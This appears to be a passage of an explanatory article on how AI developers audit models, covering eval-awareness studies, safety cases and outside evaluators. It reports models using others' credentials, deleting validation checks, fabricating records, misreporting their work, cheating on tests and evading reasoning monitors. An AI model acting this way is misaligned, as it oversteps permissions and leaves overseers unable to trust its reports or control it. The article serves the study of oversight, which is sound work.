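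Offline evaluations of the update looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing the results, and people seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the expert testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B tests were outside the training objective, but like the new reward, they largely measured whether users were pleased. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well on both. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, although they couldn't be quantified. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

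### Developers' audits in 2026

By late 2026 OpenAI was asking for evidence before training continued as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that such rigour is difficult to achieve with AI models.

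The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the guidelines in more detail. Developers should clean training data so that it doesn't reward cheating, and adjust automated graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, monitor runs live, and be able to pause them. The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not deployment.

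One recommendation is to keep graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. If no reward depends on the reasoning, training is less likely to make it look innocent, and people can still read it for signs of trouble. Penalties based on what a monitor finds have sometimes taught models to hide misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divided the evidence into fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. In the audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. The audits found models that had used other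 people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated records without telling the user.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning.

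Training a new model after one fails an audit falls somewhere between discarding the failed model and training it to pass. The new model starts from the same base, so it isn't an independent draw, and the people training it know which tests the last one failed. Whether this makes the tests less reliable depends on what they change. Training on the cause of a failure puts less optimization pressure on the test than training on the test's own prompts. In one encouraging example, OpenAI found that its models were losing track of instructions during long tasks, trained them to remember, and got a model that stayed within its instructions for longer. The company also reports that improving on evaluations built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production, which is evidence that better results on a known test can reflect real improvement.

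Automated auditors can fail in the same way as the models they examine. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours the researchers had planted. They first scored each investigation by how concerning its findings were, and then by pass or fail on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions they hadn't established.

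Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better, but the researchers had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. When half the training used such targets, a small model, Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. Rosu and Wang also cite a benchmark on which auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models trained to resist them.

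### Models that recognise a test

An audit kept out of the training objective can still lose its value if the model can tell that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. Infobae reports the figures for a test of whether agents respect warnings, which the researchers matched with anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

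All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, which is that models behave better when they detect that they are being checked.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they guessed the opposite, that they should resist malicious instructions planted in their inputs. In an experiment that supports this reading, telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

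In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An audit that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would therefore understate its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

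This is a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also conflicts less with Hsu and Arnesen's experiment than it might seem to, because the added sentence revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On a closer reading, the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the model's code.

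Infobae reports that OpenAI believes each generation of models recognises tests more easily. Stronger models notice synthetic data, obstacles that look deliberately placed, and inconsistent replies from simulated tools. According to the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. thezvi interprets the similar results as a decline, since a model that recognises more tests should find it easier to look good on them. That suspicion is reasonable, but the OpenAI study shows that recognising a test can also make a model look worse, so developers can't correct for recognition just by lowering the scores.

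Under the safety-case guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set the rates at which they would block progress. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This gap is more useful than the recognition rate because it shows whether the audit overstates or understates a model's safety.

### Outside evaluators

A developer can't easily tune a model to an audit that someone else designs and runs. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what such evaluators might check. The organisation, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants developers to support four claims: that training gave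 the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal any attempt. No one can check the first claim by questioning the finished model, because it concerns the training objective itself.

OpenAI had already run a pilot review of its agent monitoring in July and August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, and that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups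 had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of employee-level access. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms.

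The agreements differ in how independent the audits will be. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals limit its conclusions. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests but can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can improve them, so its work is closer to development than to a held-out audit.

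METR's assignment comes closest to an audit kept out of the training objective. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. The assessment covers only that run, whereas METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment.
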